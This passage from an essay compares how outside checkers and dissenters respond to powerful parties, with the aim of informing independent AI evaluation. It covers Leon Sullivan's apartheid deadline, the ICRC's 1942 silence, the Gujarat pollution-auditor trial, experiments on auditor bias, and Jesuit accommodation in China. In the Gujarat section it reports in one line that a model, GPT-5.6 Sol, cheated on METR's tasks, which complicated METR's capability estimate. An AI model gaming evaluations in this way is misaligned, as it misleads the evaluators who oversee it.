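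If a majority of investors have any λ above zero, a binding vote makes companies clean up exactly when the harm exceeds the cost, which is the best outcome for society. This is because an investor with shares in many companies bears only a tiny share of the cost of cleaning up any one of them. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have spent $19 million to incinerate a toxic substance that it was going to release into the Ohio River. The harm to society came to $350 million. By the model's logic, incineration would have cost someone with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 today about 19 cents, and brought everyone else a net gain of $331 million. A family that owned a fifth of the company would have lost $3.8 million and might well have voted against it.

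Selling shares in dirty companies works less well because selfish investors buy them. If 30% of investors refuse to hold dirty companies, share values fall by only 30% of the cost of cleaning up, and fewer than 30% of companies become clean. Broccardo and colleagues prove that nobody will divest if every investor's λ is below three quarters of *d*/*h*. With DuPont's figures, that means every investor values a dollar of other people's welfare at less than about 4 cents. The same mathematics applies to consumer boycotts. Exit can even do harm by pushing companies into changes that cost more than the damage they prevent.

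Exit does better when most investors are purely selfish. They will vote against any clean-up, so divestment by the minority is at least as effective as voting, though it never achieves the best outcome.

The result for voice assumes that the vote is binding, most investors are at least slightly responsible, investors are diversified, everyone knows the harm and the cost, and responsible investors count the cost to other shareholders as well as the harm. The binding vote matters most here because it gives shareholders a power that does not depend on threatening to leave, and few safety organisations have anything like it. Their position is usually closer to that of workers. Broccardo and colleagues expect a boycott by workers to succeed more often than one by consumers if the workers are hard to replace, as leading AI researchers are.

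They also acknowledge that their model may understate the case for exit, because it takes people's preferences as fixed. A divestment campaign may change what people care about, since it makes the news every time somebody famous joins, while a shareholder vote makes the news at most twice, when the company announces it and when the votes are counted.

### Leon Sullivan's two-year deadline

Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister and civil rights leader from Philadelphia, tried persuasion, then compromise, then withdrawal. He joined the board of General Motors in 1971 and urged the company and other American firms to leave South Africa because of apartheid, its system of racial segregation. By 1975, according to The Harvard Crimson, he had persuaded none of them.

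He then dropped the demand and instead asked companies to treat their black workers fairly. A profile, *Sullivan*, records that 12 major companies signed his principles on 1 March 1977. Boston University's *The Sullivan Principles* lists the terms, which included desegregated facilities, equal pay and training. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Sullivan Principles* reports that a consulting firm rated every signatory each year, and that from 1985 companies also had to work against unjust laws and customs. Investors used the principles to decide which companies to divest from, so a company that refused to sign could lose investors.

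Sullivan told Christianity Today (1985) that South Africa's problem was freedom, and that his principles could not solve it. In the same interview, he claimed progress in the workplace, saying that about 30% of administrative supervisors were now black and that American companies had to recognise independent black trade unions.

Critics on opposite sides thought the principles also protected the companies. Multinational Monitor's *The Slippery Sullivan Principles* (1985) said compliance had become the test of corporate respectability in South Africa, and accused companies of undermining divestment. The Heritage Foundation's *For U.S. Firms in South Africa, The Threat of Coercive Sullivan Principles* objected to the pressure on companies to sign, but agreed that the code was meant to mute criticism of American business there. It counted 146 signatories by 1983, which had spent more than $78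 million. That spending is some evidence that the principles did more than protect the companies' reputations, although it did nothing to give black South Africans the vote.

In May 1985 Sullivan said he would call on every American company to leave South Africa if apartheid had not ended within two years. The Christian Science Monitor's *US adopts wait-and-see attitude on South Africa reform* gave the deadline as 7 May 1987, while the Los Angeles Times' *Sullivan Warns Withdrawal of U.S. Firms in S. Africa Could Snowball* gave 31 May. He backed the threat with commitments from managers of pension funds, school funds and other investments that he said totalled $50 billion. He had had little leverage on the General Motors board, but now companies that ignored him might lose investors.

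Apartheid was still in force when the deadline passed. Three days later Sullivan kept his word and asked American companies to leave South Africa by March 1988. A council of 104 chief executives whose companies had signed the principles regretted his call and promised to carry on without him (*Sullivan Urges U.S. Firms to Quit S. Africa*, Los Angeles Times, 1987).

More than 100 American companies had sold their South African subsidiaries in the 18 months before Sullivan called on companies to leave, so his call cannot explain those departures, though his deadline may have hastened some of them. Broccardo and colleagues cite a study by Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), which found that divestment had no effect on the share prices of South African companies. But *Leon Sullivan's Call Strengthens the Anti-Apartheid Movement*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes an effect that share prices would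 not reflect. Sullivan had credibility in boardrooms and had spent ten years on a more conciliatory approach, so his change of mind could unite the movement and make executives reconsider. By the logic of Bayes' rule, a call to leave from someone who had tried hard to stay was more informative than one from a lifelong opponent.

Some South Africans thought Sullivan was wrong to go. *Disinvestment the ferment grows* quotes Mangosuthu Buthelezi, chief minister of the KwaZulu homeland, who said that Sullivan had removed himself from events that would bring about his own ideals. The deadline was also flawed because it threatened American companies, which could only press the South African government to end apartheid and could not end it themselves.

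### The Red Cross and the 1942 appeal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Swiss body that helps victims of war, gets access to prisoners partly by keeping its criticism of governments private. Bugnion, an ICRC director, says in his 2002 address *Dialogue with the past* that the ICRC's senior officials knew of the Nazi genocide by the summer of 1942. That summer the ICRC drafted a public appeal about the conduct of the war. One of its four points covered the deportation and massacre of civilians, and the others covered bombing, the blockade and unprotected prisoners of war.

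On 14 October the Committee decided not to issue the appeal. Even its strongest supporters thought it would change nothing. Members also feared it would harm their work with prisoners of war, and some did not want to embarrass the Swiss government. Philipp Etter, who belonged to both the Committee and that government, spoke against the appeal and helped settle the matter.

Farré (2012), in *The ICRC and the detainees in Nazi concentration camps (1942–1945)*, describes the ICRC as an essential link in a supply chain through which the American Red Cross alone sent more than 200,000 tonnes of goods to Allied prisoners. The ICRC's access did far less for people in the concentration camps, which Germany flatly refused to let it visit. In September 1942 the ICRC asked Germany to let foreign detainees receive letters and parcels, without success. A modest relief programme began after Germany gave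 permission in January 1943. By the end of the war the ICRC had sent the camps more than 122,000 parcels, but these did not reach the detainees under the harshest regime or protect anyone from torture or massacre.

The historian Jean-Claude Favez, to whom the ICRC opened its archives, concluded that it should have spoken out. Favez (1989) argued in *1942 : The International committee of the Red Cross, deportations and camps* that a strictly legalistic outlook had kept the ICRC from considering public protest as a real alternative. According to JTA's *Red Cross Admits Failing to Save Jews During War*, Jacques Moreillon, the ICRC official who had hired Favez, doubted that an appeal would have helped Jews. Moreillon also said that the ICRC's information in October 1942 was mostly indirect and incomplete. But the official who drafted the appeal said, in an interview held by the United States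 Holocaust Memorial Museum, that by that month people knew "deep down" that terrible things were happening in certain camps.

Nobody can show what a public appeal would have done, but Bugnion thinks the ICRC's worst failing was the timidity of its private protests, which it left mainly to its local delegations until the summer of 1944. No ICRC leader went to Berlin to confront the government. The ICRC had given up public protest to protect its access, and then hardly used that access to challenge the deportations. Peter Maurer, a later ICRC president, said in The Forward's *Red Cross Admits World War II Failings as Holocaust Spread* that the organisation had kept up the illusion that Nazi Germany was a "regular partner".

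### Conditions for breaking silence

In 1981 the ICRC adopted written guidelines on how it would respond to violations of the laws of war, and published them so that governments could predict its behaviour. The current version, *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), says that the ICRC's confidentiality depends on the authorities' commitment to take account of its recommendations.

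If private talks fail, the ICRC may quietly ask other governments for help. It may also announce that the talks are going badly, without describing the violations, so that nobody mistakes its silence for approval. METR kept a similar option when it reserved the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its evidence. The ICRC allows itself to condemn a violation publicly only if all four of these conditions hold:

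- The violations are major, and repeated or likely to be repeated.
- Its delegates have seen them, or reliable and verifiable sources have established them.
- Private efforts have failed to stop them.
- Publicity is in the interest of the people affected.

It is unclear whether these rules would have required an appeal in October 1942. The deportations met the first condition, but ICRC officials have disagreed about how good the organisation's information was and whether publicity would have helped. Its leaders had also barely tried private protest. They might have answered that more talks were pointless, since the guidelines' commentary makes some allowance for violations that are plainly deliberate policy. Even so, the third condition would have required leaders who wanted to stay silent to show that they were pressing Germany in private, and this would have exposed the failing that Bugnion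 thought worst.

Sullivan's deadline was a fixed date, so everyone could tell when it had passed, and he would have lost credibility by ignoring it. The ICRC has to judge whether its conditions for speaking out have been met, and even then it doesn't have to speak, so a government has less reason to fear them. But this discretion lets the ICRC stay silent when speaking would get prisoners killed, which a fixed date would not allow. Either kind of condition can fail if the organisation that set it changes its mind, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

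## Experiments on dependent checkers and gradual concessions

An evaluator that depends on the company it tests has a reason to approve everything, as the hypothetical evaluator A did. Outsiders seldom know how often this happens, because they cannot see what an honest report would have shown. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists addressed this problem by sending a second team to measure the same pollution.

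### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants in Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could remove any that filed false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, but plants paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

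Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their randomised trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
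- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool.
- They had engineering colleges re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year they paid auditors by accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors had not known this could happen.

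| | Plant hires its auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. If auditors erred only in the plants' favour, about a third of the "compliant" readings were false under the old system and one in twelve under the new one.

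Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors under the old system reported 73% of plants between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The re-checks found 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit, compared with the 7% that auditors had reported over it. Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that auditors were making up a safe number to save the cost of measuring.

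Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when working under the reform. The improvement therefore didn't come from more honest firms signing up. Higher fees alone don't explain it either, since a firm with more money could have done better work for all its clients.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the reform also polluted less than plants under the old system, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit,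 but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The size of the average effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for much of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the reforms depend on each other, because lenient auditors get more work if plants can still choose their auditor, and auditors can keep a higher fee and still invent readings if nobody re-checks them. A reformer who set up a common fund for AI evaluators but let each company pick its own evaluator would have little reason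 to expect the results seen in Gujarat.

Re-checks also need something that two competent teams would measure in the same way. METR's estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so a second team could disagree with the first without either being dishonest. The trial by Duflo and colleagues lasted only two years, and they warn that re-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

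In every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. Credit rating is a partial exception, because some agencies charge investors instead of the companies they rate. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

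### When people try to be impartial

Inventing a smoke reading is deliberate, but a biased judgement can be sincere. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If this theory is right, penalties for lying will address only part of the problem, because these professionals believe what they sign.

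Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments on this. For the first, they recruited 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%.

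That is a small difference, and the cases were hypothetical. But the auditors had good reason to be on their guard against bias. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Merely imagining an employer still affected their answers, whereas in practice an auditor knows the client personally and hopes to keep the contract.

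The second experiment used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They were negotiating the sale of a fictional company, which a panel of eight professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenter a private valuation and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the professors' figure. The clients never saw this valuation, so the advisers had nothing to gain by slanting it. Sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

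The advisers knew that their role had affected their valuations, but underestimated how much. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their valuation by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. These estimates imply a gap of about $1 million between the two groups, but the actual gap was almost $8 million.

Some advisers earned a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some depended on the client for a bonus afterwards. These differences had no significant effect on the private valuations, and even advisers on a flat fee favoured their client. But the experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

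In the third experiment, with another 112 people, Moore and colleagues paid every adviser a flat fee and varied how well advisers knew their clients. The bias appeared again. Advisers who never met their client seemed somewhat less biased than the others, but the difference could have been due to chance. More than half of the advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation, but only a quarter were.

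Advisers saw their client's valuation before giving their own, so that number may have caused some of the bias. In the second experiment, however, the role still had an effect after the researchers controlled for the client's figure. A bigger limitation is that these volunteers began as advocates and then had to become neutral, whereas an evaluator is supposed to be neutral from the start. The accountants in the first experiment were closer to an evaluator's position, and they showed a much smaller effect.

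Moore and colleagues doubt that the threat of punishment can do much about a bias that people cannot see. The Gujarat results do not necessarily contradict this, although the same firms became more honest when their pay and supervision changed. Duflo and colleagues had also ended the plants' power to choose their auditors, and the false readings they found were largely fabrications, which a firm can stop producing once it has a reason to. Incentives may do less for someone who is sincerely trying to judge an ambiguous case. AI evaluators do both kinds of work. Recording whether a model passed a test is like taking a smoke reading, but deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable is more like valuing a company. Re-checks could make the records more accurate without reducing bias in the judgments about risk.

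### Small steps and repeated choices

People who worry about accommodation often expect it to happen gradually, with each concession seeming minor compared with the last, but the best-known experiment on this has not held up.

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with someone's estimate of the total. Participants could reject the estimate or sign a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but faced a one in ten chance of a check and a $5 fine if the estimate was too far off. One group saw the estimates rise by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. The other saw accurate estimates for ten rounds and then a jump to $14. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. The group that saw the gradual rise reportedly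 approved 52% of them, and the other group 24%.

A second study with 74 people produced a similar result. When participants later estimated the money themselves, those who had seen the gradual rise also guessed higher, averaging $11.14 compared with $10.23. Gino and Bazerman suggested that people judge each new case against the last one they accepted.

In February 2025 Bazerman withdrew his support for the paper. He explained why on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record what they know about the data behind their joint papers. He wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of one representative study, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He also reported that he had never had access to the raw data and did not have the data needed to reproduce the published results. The 52% and 24% should no longer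 count as evidence that people notice gradual misconduct less easily than sudden misconduct, though one failed replication does not prove that they notice both equally easily.

*The Slippery Slope* (2015) looks at people's own misconduct rather than their tolerance of other people's. It examines whether small transgressions lead to larger ones, and whether making excuses for themselves helps people go further. Big Think quotes researchers who gave people a series of problems on which they could cheat. Half cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60% cheated in the last, for $2.50. Among people who had no chance to cheat until the last round, about 30% did. This fits the idea of a slippery slope, but the first group had also had two earlier rounds to learn that nobody would stop them.

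Facing the same decision repeatedly may make people more likely to give in, even if the concessions never get bigger. In 2013 Falk and Szech reported that people were more willing to let a mouse die for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone, and concluded that markets erode moral values. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main result but attributed it to repetition, since the traders had made the decision repeatedly and the others only once. When both groups repeated the decision, the difference went away.

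That result bears on organisations that face the same request every year. A safety team that refuses to shorten its tests in March may agree in September, even though the request has not changed and the team has made no smaller concessions in between. Repetition could also have worn down the Vietnam-era officials in Thomson's "effectiveness trap". Comparing each year's terms with the original agreement helps guard against both repeated pressure and gradual concessions. The comparison takes little effort, so it is worth doing even though the experimental evidence for the effect of small steps is weak.

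### Someone else will do it

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, studied when people use the replacement argument. Participants could act selfishly at someone else's expense, in situations where another participant might do so if they declined. In the 2017 working-paper version, they reported that people did not use this excuse where a social norm marked the selfish act as immoral. Where there was no such norm, people were more inclined to be selfish if someone else could take their place.

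By 2023 they were more cautious, writing that their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse. If the pattern is real, the replacement argument will be most tempting in a new field such as AI, where people have not agreed on what counts as misconduct. It would also give evaluators a reason to agree on common standards before a company asks any of them for concessions.

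Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, compared decisions made alone with decisions made in a group. In one condition, each participant decided alone whether to take money and have one mouse killed. In the other, eight people decided at the same time, and eight mice died if even one person chose the money. Significantly more people chose to kill in a group. The researchers then repeated the comparison with charity in place of mice.

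The arithmetic of the group condition shows why refusing can seem pointless. A refusal saves the mice only if the other seven people refuse as well. If each of them refuses with probability *q*, the average number of mice that one refusal saves is:

`8 × q^7`

At *q* = 0.5 this is about 0.06 of a mouse, so a participant who thinks each of the others is as likely to refuse as not will expect refusing to have almost no effect. At *q* = 0.9 it is about 3.8, far more than the one mouse that someone deciding alone can save. The expected number saved is the same in both conditions when *q* is about 0.74. Whether refusing looks futile therefore depends on what people believe about each other, and a group of pessimists can kill eight mice that most of them would have spared if they had decided separately.

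The rule leads to more deaths even if nobody's behaviour changes. Suppose half of all people would kill when deciding alone. Eight people deciding separately would kill four mice on average, but under the rule the group would spare the mice only if all eight refused, which would happen one time in 256.

An AI company follows the same rule if it can release a model once any one of eight evaluators approves it. If it needed approval from all eight, any one of them could stop the release by refusing, so none could say that refusing made no difference. Real evaluators could also talk to each other beforehand, unlike people making simultaneous choices in a laboratory.

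These experiments measure how people respond to the possibility of a replacement. The experimenters decide whether a replacement exists, whereas outside the laboratory somebody has to find that out.

### Dependent auditors compared with no auditors

An organisation that is thinking of leaving wants to know what would happen without it. The Gujarat trial comes closest to a real case, but it does not show this, because Duflo and colleagues compared dependent auditors with independent ones and had no group of plants without auditors. Auditors under the old system still reported about 15% of readings as over the limit, when the true share was 44%. Those reports may have been better than nothing, or they may have been useless, since the regulator trusted the audits so little that it reviewed them mainly as a formality. The industry had asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator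 did not follow them up.

If an honest auditor in Gujarat had resigned in protest in 2008, the plant could have bought a report elsewhere for a few hundred dollars. The reform came from researchers and a regulator with the authority to change who hired the auditors. The trial gives auditors strong grounds to ask for that change, but it cannot show whether staying or resigning would have brought it about sooner.

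## Catholic missions and the Chinese state, from Ricci to the 2018 agreement

The history of Catholic missions in China, unlike the Gujarat trial, allows us to compare people who accepted a powerful party's terms with people who refused them. In 1706 the Kangxi emperor told missionaries to accept his conditions or leave. Most of the Jesuits accepted, and more than a dozen other missionaries refused. By then the Jesuits had spent over a century adapting to Chinese life so that they could stay.

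### What Ricci changed and what he kept

Matteo Ricci, an Italian Jesuit, arrived in the Portuguese port of Macau in 1582 and settled in southern China the next year. He first dressed as a Buddhist monk, then changed to a scholar's silk gown, which carried more prestige. He learned classical Chinese and argued in *The True Meaning of the Lord of Heaven* that Confucianism and Christianity were largely compatible. His usual name for God was *Tianzhu* ("Lord of Heaven"), but he also accepted two words from the Confucian classics, *Tian* (Heaven) and *Shangdi* (Supreme Emperor).

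Ritual was a harder problem. Chinese families bowed, burned incense and set out food before tablets bearing their ancestors' names, and officials honoured Confucius in his temples. Ricci thought these rites were mainly civil acts of respect, and he let converts continue them within limits. An official who refused to honour Confucius could hardly keep his post, so Ricci's decision allowed officials to become Catholics without giving up their careers.

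Ricci did not compromise on marriage or on the worship of other gods. The scholar Li Zhizao worked with Ricci for years, but the Jesuits baptised him only in 1610, after he had given up his concubine. Ricci also attacked Buddhism in print, and Buddhist monks wrote replies.

In 1601 the Wanli emperor let Ricci live in Beijing and gave him a stipend, though the two never met. When Ricci died in 1610, China had about 2,500 Catholics.

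### Astronomers and gun-founders

Ricci's successors made themselves useful to the court. The emperor had a ritual duty to predict eclipses and issue an accurate calendar, and the Jesuits' methods were better than those of his own astronomers. After the Manchus founded the Qing dynasty in 1644, the German Jesuit Johann Adam Schall von Bell became director of their Astronomical Bureau.

Schall had also made cannon for the previous dynasty, the Ming, to defend Beijing. When rebels reached the city in 1644 and the emperor tried to escape, his own eunuchs fired Schall's guns at him, according to *Catholic Missions and the Expansion of Christianity, 1644–1800* (2010). *Jesuits as Diplomats in the Service of Chinese Emperors* (von Collani, 2024) describes how Jesuits then served both sides in the war between the Qing and the surviving Ming princes. While Schall worked for the Qing, the Jesuit Andreas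 Koffler baptised the infant son of a Ming claimant and named him Constantine, after the first Christian emperor of Rome. Another Jesuit, Ferdinand Verbiest, later cast cannon for Kangxi. Making guns for a ruler goes well beyond accommodating custom, but the missionaries' main dispute was about ancestor tablets.

These services did not keep the Jesuits safe. In 1664 a Chinese scholar accused Schall of plotting against the state and of errors in the calendar. The court imprisoned four Jesuits but executed five of the Chinese Christian astronomers who worked with them. It also sent about two dozen missionaries to Canton. Kangxi, then a teenager, restored the Jesuits to favour after Verbiest's astronomical predictions proved more accurate than his rivals'.

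In 1689 two Jesuits interpreted at the talks that fixed the border between China and Russia. Three years later the emperor Kangxi issued an edict of toleration, which von Collani describes as giving Christianity the same rights as Buddhism and Daoism. In 1693 French Jesuits cured Kangxi's fever with quinine, and he gave them land in Beijing for a house and a church. China had about 250,000 Catholics by 1700, or 0.17% of the population (Menegon 2018, *The Christian Conundrum of Yongzheng*). The Jesuits also hoped to convert Kangxi, but he never became a Christian.

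### The case against the rites

Dominicans and Franciscans began arriving from the Spanish Philippines in the 1630s, and many worked among villagers in the south-eastern province of Fujian. They could argue that a rite means whatever the people performing it believe it means. A scholar might bow to a tablet only to remember his father, but many villagers believed that the soul was present in the tablet and asked it for help. On this view, a convert who joined them was worshipping someone other than God, and a missionary who allowed the rites had baptised him without converting him.

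The friars also objected to *Tian*, because it could mean the sky or an impersonal principle. Niccolò Longobardo, who succeeded Ricci as head of the Jesuit mission, shared their doubts about Ricci's vocabulary. The Jesuits were not neutral in the dispute, since their place in China depended on the outcome.

The Jesuits' opponents had interests of their own, including rivalry between religious orders and between the European crowns that sponsored them. But people did not always side with their own order. In 1693 Charles Maigrot, a French missionary in charge of the Church in Fujian, banned the rites there. *Chinese Rites Controversy* notes that the ban angered many Augustinians and Franciscans and a few Dominicans, as well as the Jesuits. Claude de Visdelou, one of the Jesuits who had cured Kangxi, sided with the critics.

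In 1700 the Jesuits asked Kangxi what the rites meant, and he confirmed their account. The authorities in Rome disregarded his answer because they thought a pagan emperor's opinion had no theological value. Kangxi was an excellent source on what the state intended by its ceremonies for Confucius, but a much weaker one on what ordinary people, such as farmers in Fujian, believed about their dead relatives.

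### Rome's rulings

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1645 | Rome condemned the rites as a Dominican, Juan Bautista de Morales, had described them. |
| 1656 | Rome allowed the rites as a Jesuit, Martino Martini, had described them. |
| 1704 | Pope Clement XI banned the rites, and the use of *Tian* and *Shangdi* for God. |
| 1715 | Clement repeated the ban and required missionaries to swear to obey it. |
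| 1742 | Pope Benedict XIV confirmed the ban, cancelled exceptions that a papal envoy had granted, and forbade further debate. |

The first two decisions conflicted less than they appear to, because each was based on a different description of the rites. In 1669 Rome ruled that both still applied, so a missionary could follow either one, depending on what he thought his own converts were doing.

The decree of 1704 removed that freedom. It upheld Maigrot's order and banned a simple rite that Maigrot had tolerated. The 1715 version forbade converts even to attend the main rites as bystanders. It also barred Catholic officials and successful examination candidates from the ceremonies for Confucius that their positions required. Clement's rulings thus made it very difficult to be both a Catholic and an official, which Ricci had made possible.

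### The emperor's certificate

Clement sent an envoy, Charles-Thomas Maillard de Tournon, who reached Beijing in December 1705. Kangxi received him with great honour at first, but the mood changed after Maigrot came to court as an expert on Confucianism and told the emperor that it was incompatible with Christianity. In December 1706 Kangxi expelled Maigrot and two other missionaries.

Kangxi then required anyone who wanted to preach in China to obtain a certificate, the *piao*. Von Collani explains that applicants had to promise to obey Chinese law, follow Ricci's method and stay in China for life. Early in 1707 Tournon responded by forbidding the rites on pain of excommunication. Missionaries who took the certificate and kept their promise now risked that penalty, while those who refused it risked expulsion from China. Kangxi sent Tournon to Macau, where he died in confinement in 1710.

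Most of the Jesuits signed, while more than a dozen Franciscans, Dominicans and others refused and had to leave, according to Samurai Archives, a history wiki drawing on the historian Jonathan Spence. Some missionaries did not fit neatly into either group. Bernardino della Chiesa, the bishop of Beijing, obtained a certificate in 1707 and later submitted to the papal ban, according to a chronology kept by the Asien-Orient-Institut Universität Zürich. Johannes Müllener opposed the Jesuits' method and was deported several times, according to the same institute. He lost his legal status but kept his access to Chinese Catholics by returning to work in secret, and he died in Sichuan in 1742 as the bishop in charge of the Church there.

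Those who signed could work openly, but von Collani writes that the Jesuits kept reports of the papal ban from the court for a long time because they feared Kangxi's anger. Kangxi was meanwhile waiting for an answer from Rome. His first two envoys, both Jesuits, had drowned off Portugal, and Church authorities kept a later one, Antonio Provana, in Europe for ten years. In 1716 Kangxi declared in an open letter, printed in red and signed by sixteen missionaries at court, that he would believe nothing from Rome until his envoys returned (translated in Boston College's *Red Manifesto*). The Jesuits had kept their place at court partly by letting the emperor misunderstand the Church's position, which made their access less useful for settling the dispute.

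A second papal envoy brought the ban to Beijing, and in 1721 Kangxi wrote that Westerners should no longer preach in China. Menegon found that Kangxi delayed and limited the circulation of his own orders and did not enforce them.

### Did the papal ban destroy the mission?

The order of events supports the usual account, in which the Jesuits' flexibility opened China and the pope's rigidity closed it. A Macmillan textbook calls the papal rulings and Kangxi's angry response a major turning point, after which missionaries lost favour at court. However, Kangxi did not enforce a ban himself. His son Yongzheng, who came to the throne in December 1722, did so in 1724, when he prohibited Christianity in the provinces.

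Yongzheng had his own reasons. Menegon argues that he wanted to unite Confucianism, Buddhism and Daoism in support of the state, and worried about unofficial sects, European power and factions at court. He had won a bitter struggle for the succession, and the Jesuit João Mourão, who had signed the Red Manifesto, was close to one of the emperor's defeated brothers. Yongzheng exiled Mourão and had him executed in 1726.

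The historian Litian Swen places even more weight on the change of emperor. In Swen's account, reviewed by Laamann (2022), the court Jesuits belonged to Kangxi's household under a Manchu custom of master and servant. Kangxi protected them for that reason, and the protection ended when he died. Laamann doubts that "slavery" is the right word for the relationship, but Swen's argument does not depend on it. If Swen is right, a more flexible pope could have kept Kangxi's friendship and still lost access to the provinces under Kangxi's son.

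Resentment among the Han Chinese majority, whom the Manchus ruled, may also have mattered. *The Xiyang People in the Early Qing Empire, 1644-1724* (Kang 2022) argues that the Europeans' presence revived Han prejudice against outsiders and eventually hostility to the Manchus. The rites dispute would have made this worse, because it left Manchu emperors protecting foreigners who condemned Confucian ceremonies. The papal ban and court politics were therefore partly linked causes.

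Christian History Institute's *Was It Worth It?* estimates that China had about 250,000 Catholics in 1800, the same as Menegon's figure for 1700. But China's population had more than doubled. Using the institute's figure of 362 million people in 1812, Catholics had fallen from 0.17% of the population to about 0.07%. These rough estimates suggest that the Church survived but stopped growing for a century. Laamann points out that Christianity took root as a folk religion after 1724, despite having fewer European missionaries. The papal ban probably contributed to that change by making it very hard for officials to be Catholic, which left the Church with fewer powerful protectors.

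The certificate allowed those who signed to work legally in the provinces for about 17 more years. But in 1724, Yongzheng expelled missionaries from the provinces whether or not they had accepted his father's terms. Chinese Christians had to give up their churches. A memorial quoted in The China Project's *The Yongzheng Emperor and Christianity in China* proposed converting the buildings to public use and punishing anyone who continued to meet for prayer.

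Yongzheng let missionaries with technical skills stay in Beijing and keep their churches there. He explained in his edict that "because these men understand mathematics, therefore our government employs them". In terms of the earlier bargaining model, he kept the people who would have been hard to replace. Astronomy gave the court Jesuits lasting protection, but their tolerance of the rites was not enough to save their colleagues elsewhere. The court Jesuits still used their position to help priests and Catholics who were working illegally in the provinces.

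In 1939 Pope Pius XII reversed Rome's policy, allowing Catholics to attend ceremonies for Confucius and bow before the dead, and no longer requiring missionaries to take the oath. The decree's stated reason was that these customs might once have been religious but had become civil over the centuries, so Rome did not concede that Ricci had been right about the rites in 1600.

The decision also followed assurances from the government of Manchukuo, the state Japan set up in Manchuria, that the ceremonies were purely civil. Rome had accepted a similar argument about Japan's Shinto shrines in 1936. It now took a government's word about the meaning of a rite, which it had refused to do with the Kangxi emperor. But a government that requires people to attend a ceremony may want more from them than respect for Confucius, so a church that accepts the ceremony as custom may also be yielding to the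 government.

### The agreement on bishops

After the Communists took power in 1949, the government expelled foreign missionaries and broke with the Vatican. In 1957 it set up the Chinese Catholic Patriotic Association to supervise the Church, and from 1958 bishops in the official church ordained new bishops without the pope's approval. Many Catholics stayed loyal to Rome and worshipped illegally in what became known as the underground church.

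On 22 September 2018 the Vatican and Beijing signed a provisional agreement on choosing bishops. They renewed it for two years in 2020, for two more in 2022, and for four in 2024, but have never published the text. *Erneut Bischof in China in Abstimmung mit dem Vatikan eingesetzt*, a report by the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, explains the procedure as outsiders understand it. A candidate is first named with the Communist Party's consent, and he is ordained only if the pope accepts him.

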